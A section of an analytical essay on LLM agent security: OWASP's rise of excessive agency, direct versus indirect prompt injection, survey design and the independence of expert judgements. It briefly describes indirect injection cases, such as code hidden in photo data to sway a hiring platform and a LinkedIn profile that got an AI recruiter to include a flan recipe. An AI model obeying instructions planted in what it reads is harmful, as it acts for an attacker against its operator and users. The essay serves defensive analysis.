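Excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list to third in 2026. The term means giving an application more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Respan gives the example of an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send email. OWASP defines this weakness by what the application can do, regardless of what caused the model to misbehave, so an operator can reduce it without deciding whether direct or indirect attacks are riskier.

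OWASP's leaders recommend the same approach for the whole list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes their advice to stop trying to build a model that can't be fooled and instead build a system in which nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Like other limits on an agent's access, this protects an operator's own data against both direct and indirect attacks but does much less to prevent misuse.

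Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with part of this advice. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", because an agent with too little freedom can't find and repair its own security flaws. He also argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when the agent generates it anew each time. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt.

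This is a good objection to asking a person to approve every step, but it is weaker against fixed limits, because software can block all payments above $500 without predicting why an agent might attempt one. Even fast detection also comes too late for some losses, such as a leaked medical record.

### Asking practitioners about each route

OWASP's vote is in effect a survey of security practitioners, but it can't show whether they fear direct or indirect attacks more, because prompt injection covers both. Someone worried only about dishonest customers would vote for the same entry as someone worried only about planted emails.

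CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) distinguishes between direct and indirect attacks. The security vendor argues that many security teams understand direct attacks on their companies' agents but are less prepared for indirect ones. It cites no survey to support this. The one survey it cites, by the payroll company Gusto, found that 45% of employees used AI tools without their IT department's knowledge, which supports the narrower point that companies can't protect agents they don't know about.

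CrowdStrike's examples of indirect attacks are also mostly minor. One job applicant hid more than 120 lines of code in a photo's file data to influence a hiring platform. Another person used a LinkedIn profile to instruct AI recruiters to include a recipe for flan, and one of them included it.

Researchers would learn more from a survey about a specific agent, because the same person could reasonably give different answers for a support agent and a coding agent. They should ask how many direct and how many indirect attacks the respondent's company confirmed in the past year, what each kind cost, and which kind the respondent expects to cost more in the next year. They should also ask whether the company keeps the records needed to detect each kind. Otherwise, a company with no logs of what its agents read would look the same as one that had suffered no indirect attacks.

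### How much the agreement is worth

Agreement between experts is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions independently. In an invented example, five bodies all judge indirect attacks to be the larger risk, and each has a 70% chance of judging correctly. Five independent judgements would raise the odds that they are right from even to (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If all five relied on the same study, the odds would be only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1.

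The security bodies and developers share people and evidence. Dziemian and colleagues, who analysed the 2026 competition, include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and three of the five people who wrote NIST's summary of the public comments. The competition tested only indirect attacks, so it can show that planted text is a real weakness but not that it is a larger risk than a hostile user.

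Several of the other judgements are linked to OWASP's lists. David C and CrowdStrike both cite OWASP's ranking of prompt injection as the top risk, and people from NIST, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business helped review the agent list. Voters have also seen the earlier lists, and auditors and corporate buyers often treat OWASP's guidance as a baseline, so a risk that has ranked first for years gets more attention and probably more votes.

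Commercial interests are a smaller problem for this comparison. Security vendors sponsor the OWASP project, and Wilson is an executive at one, Exabeam. Vendors benefit if companies worry about prompt injection, but they don't obviously benefit if companies worry about one route more than the other. CrowdStrike, for instance, sells protection against both.

The bodies are also responsible for different victims, so two of them could rank direct and indirect attacks differently and both be right. OWASP writes mainly for people who build and protect applications, so it concentrates on losses to those applications and their users. CAISI's consultation concerned the security of agents themselves, while NIST's guidance on misuse is meant to protect the public from what developers release.
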